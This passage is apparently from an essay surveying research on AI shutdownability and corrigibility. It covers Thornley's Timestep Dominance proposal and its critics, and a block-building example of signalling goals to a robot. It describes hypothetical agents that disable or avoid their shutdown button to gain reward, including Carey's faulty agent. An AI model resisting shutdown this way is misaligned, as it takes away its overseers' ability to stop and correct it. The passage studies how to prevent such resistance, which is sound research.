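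In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. His reason is a theorem that, under some standard assumptions, an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what would happen if it stayed on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what would happen if it shut down. An agent with neither preference has no motive to do either.

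Suppose a robot is equally likely to shut down after two steps, collecting 4 coins, or to run for five, collecting 10. It can disable its shutdown button at a cost of 0.1 coins, which guarantees the longer run. An ordinary robot disables the button because it expects 9.9 coins if it does and 7 if it doesn't. Thornley's robot compares only runs of the same length. Disabling the button would leave it with 3.9 coins instead of 4 in a short run and 9.9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. *The Shutdown Problem* builds on a principle of this kind, called Timestep Dominance. Similar reasoning ruled out asking the gym member, because a penalty of 0.1 made asking worse under every prior, but here the cost applies to resisting shutdown and so favours accepting it.

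In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train such agents with a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing well at each length. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds, and that the agents came close to the best possible result at both.

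Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's agent gives up too much performance. In one grid, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent usually presses it, while Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the longer run. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, which Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown.

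John Wentworth and David Lorell object that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to choose worse strategies than others available to it. For example, it might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, because it can't rank B against either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against this objection. The agent in the example could avoid the loss by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than it had already given up.

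Benavoli and colleagues propose a different built-in preference, which ranks obedience to shutdown instructions above everything else, so that no number of coins could make up for disobedience. They admit that a machine would find this priority hard to learn from people's choices. The priority would also have to cover attempts to stop people from giving the instruction, or the agent could avoid the button as Carey's faulty agent did.

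### What would close the gap

A fortnight's trial in the new flat could provide evidence that separates the gym member's two objectives. She will find out whether she misses the journey, and her answer about a longer lease will reflect that. Even if the trial lowers her payoff by 1, it is worth between 1 and 7 over the range of priors, and it is better than both renting immediately and switching off at every value of p. The trial therefore gives the assistant a new reason to ask.

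A person who already knows what she wants may be able to show it through her choice of action, but this can fail. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape from blocks, with two blocks already in place. One possible shape needs the next two blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. If she puts a block at the side, the robot raises this to 1/3. The other shape is still more probable, so the robot puts the next block on top. If she starts with a block on top instead, the robot puts the next one at the side, so she can't prevent the wrong shape with either move.

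The robot does better if it assumes she is choosing her action to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could just as easily have put her block on top, so a block at the side now indicates the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the robot learns the goal in one step this way whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort. However, a person who wanted the second shape and put her block at the side without thinking would get the wrong one. The method also can't help someone who doesn't know what she wants, such as the gym member before her trial.

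After the trial, the assistant has little reason to ask her about the flat again, unless what she enjoys might change. If it might, the assistant will keep learning from her answers, so it will have a continuing reason to let her overrule it. That reason would come from new questions that she can answer, and the old ambiguity would contribute nothing to it.
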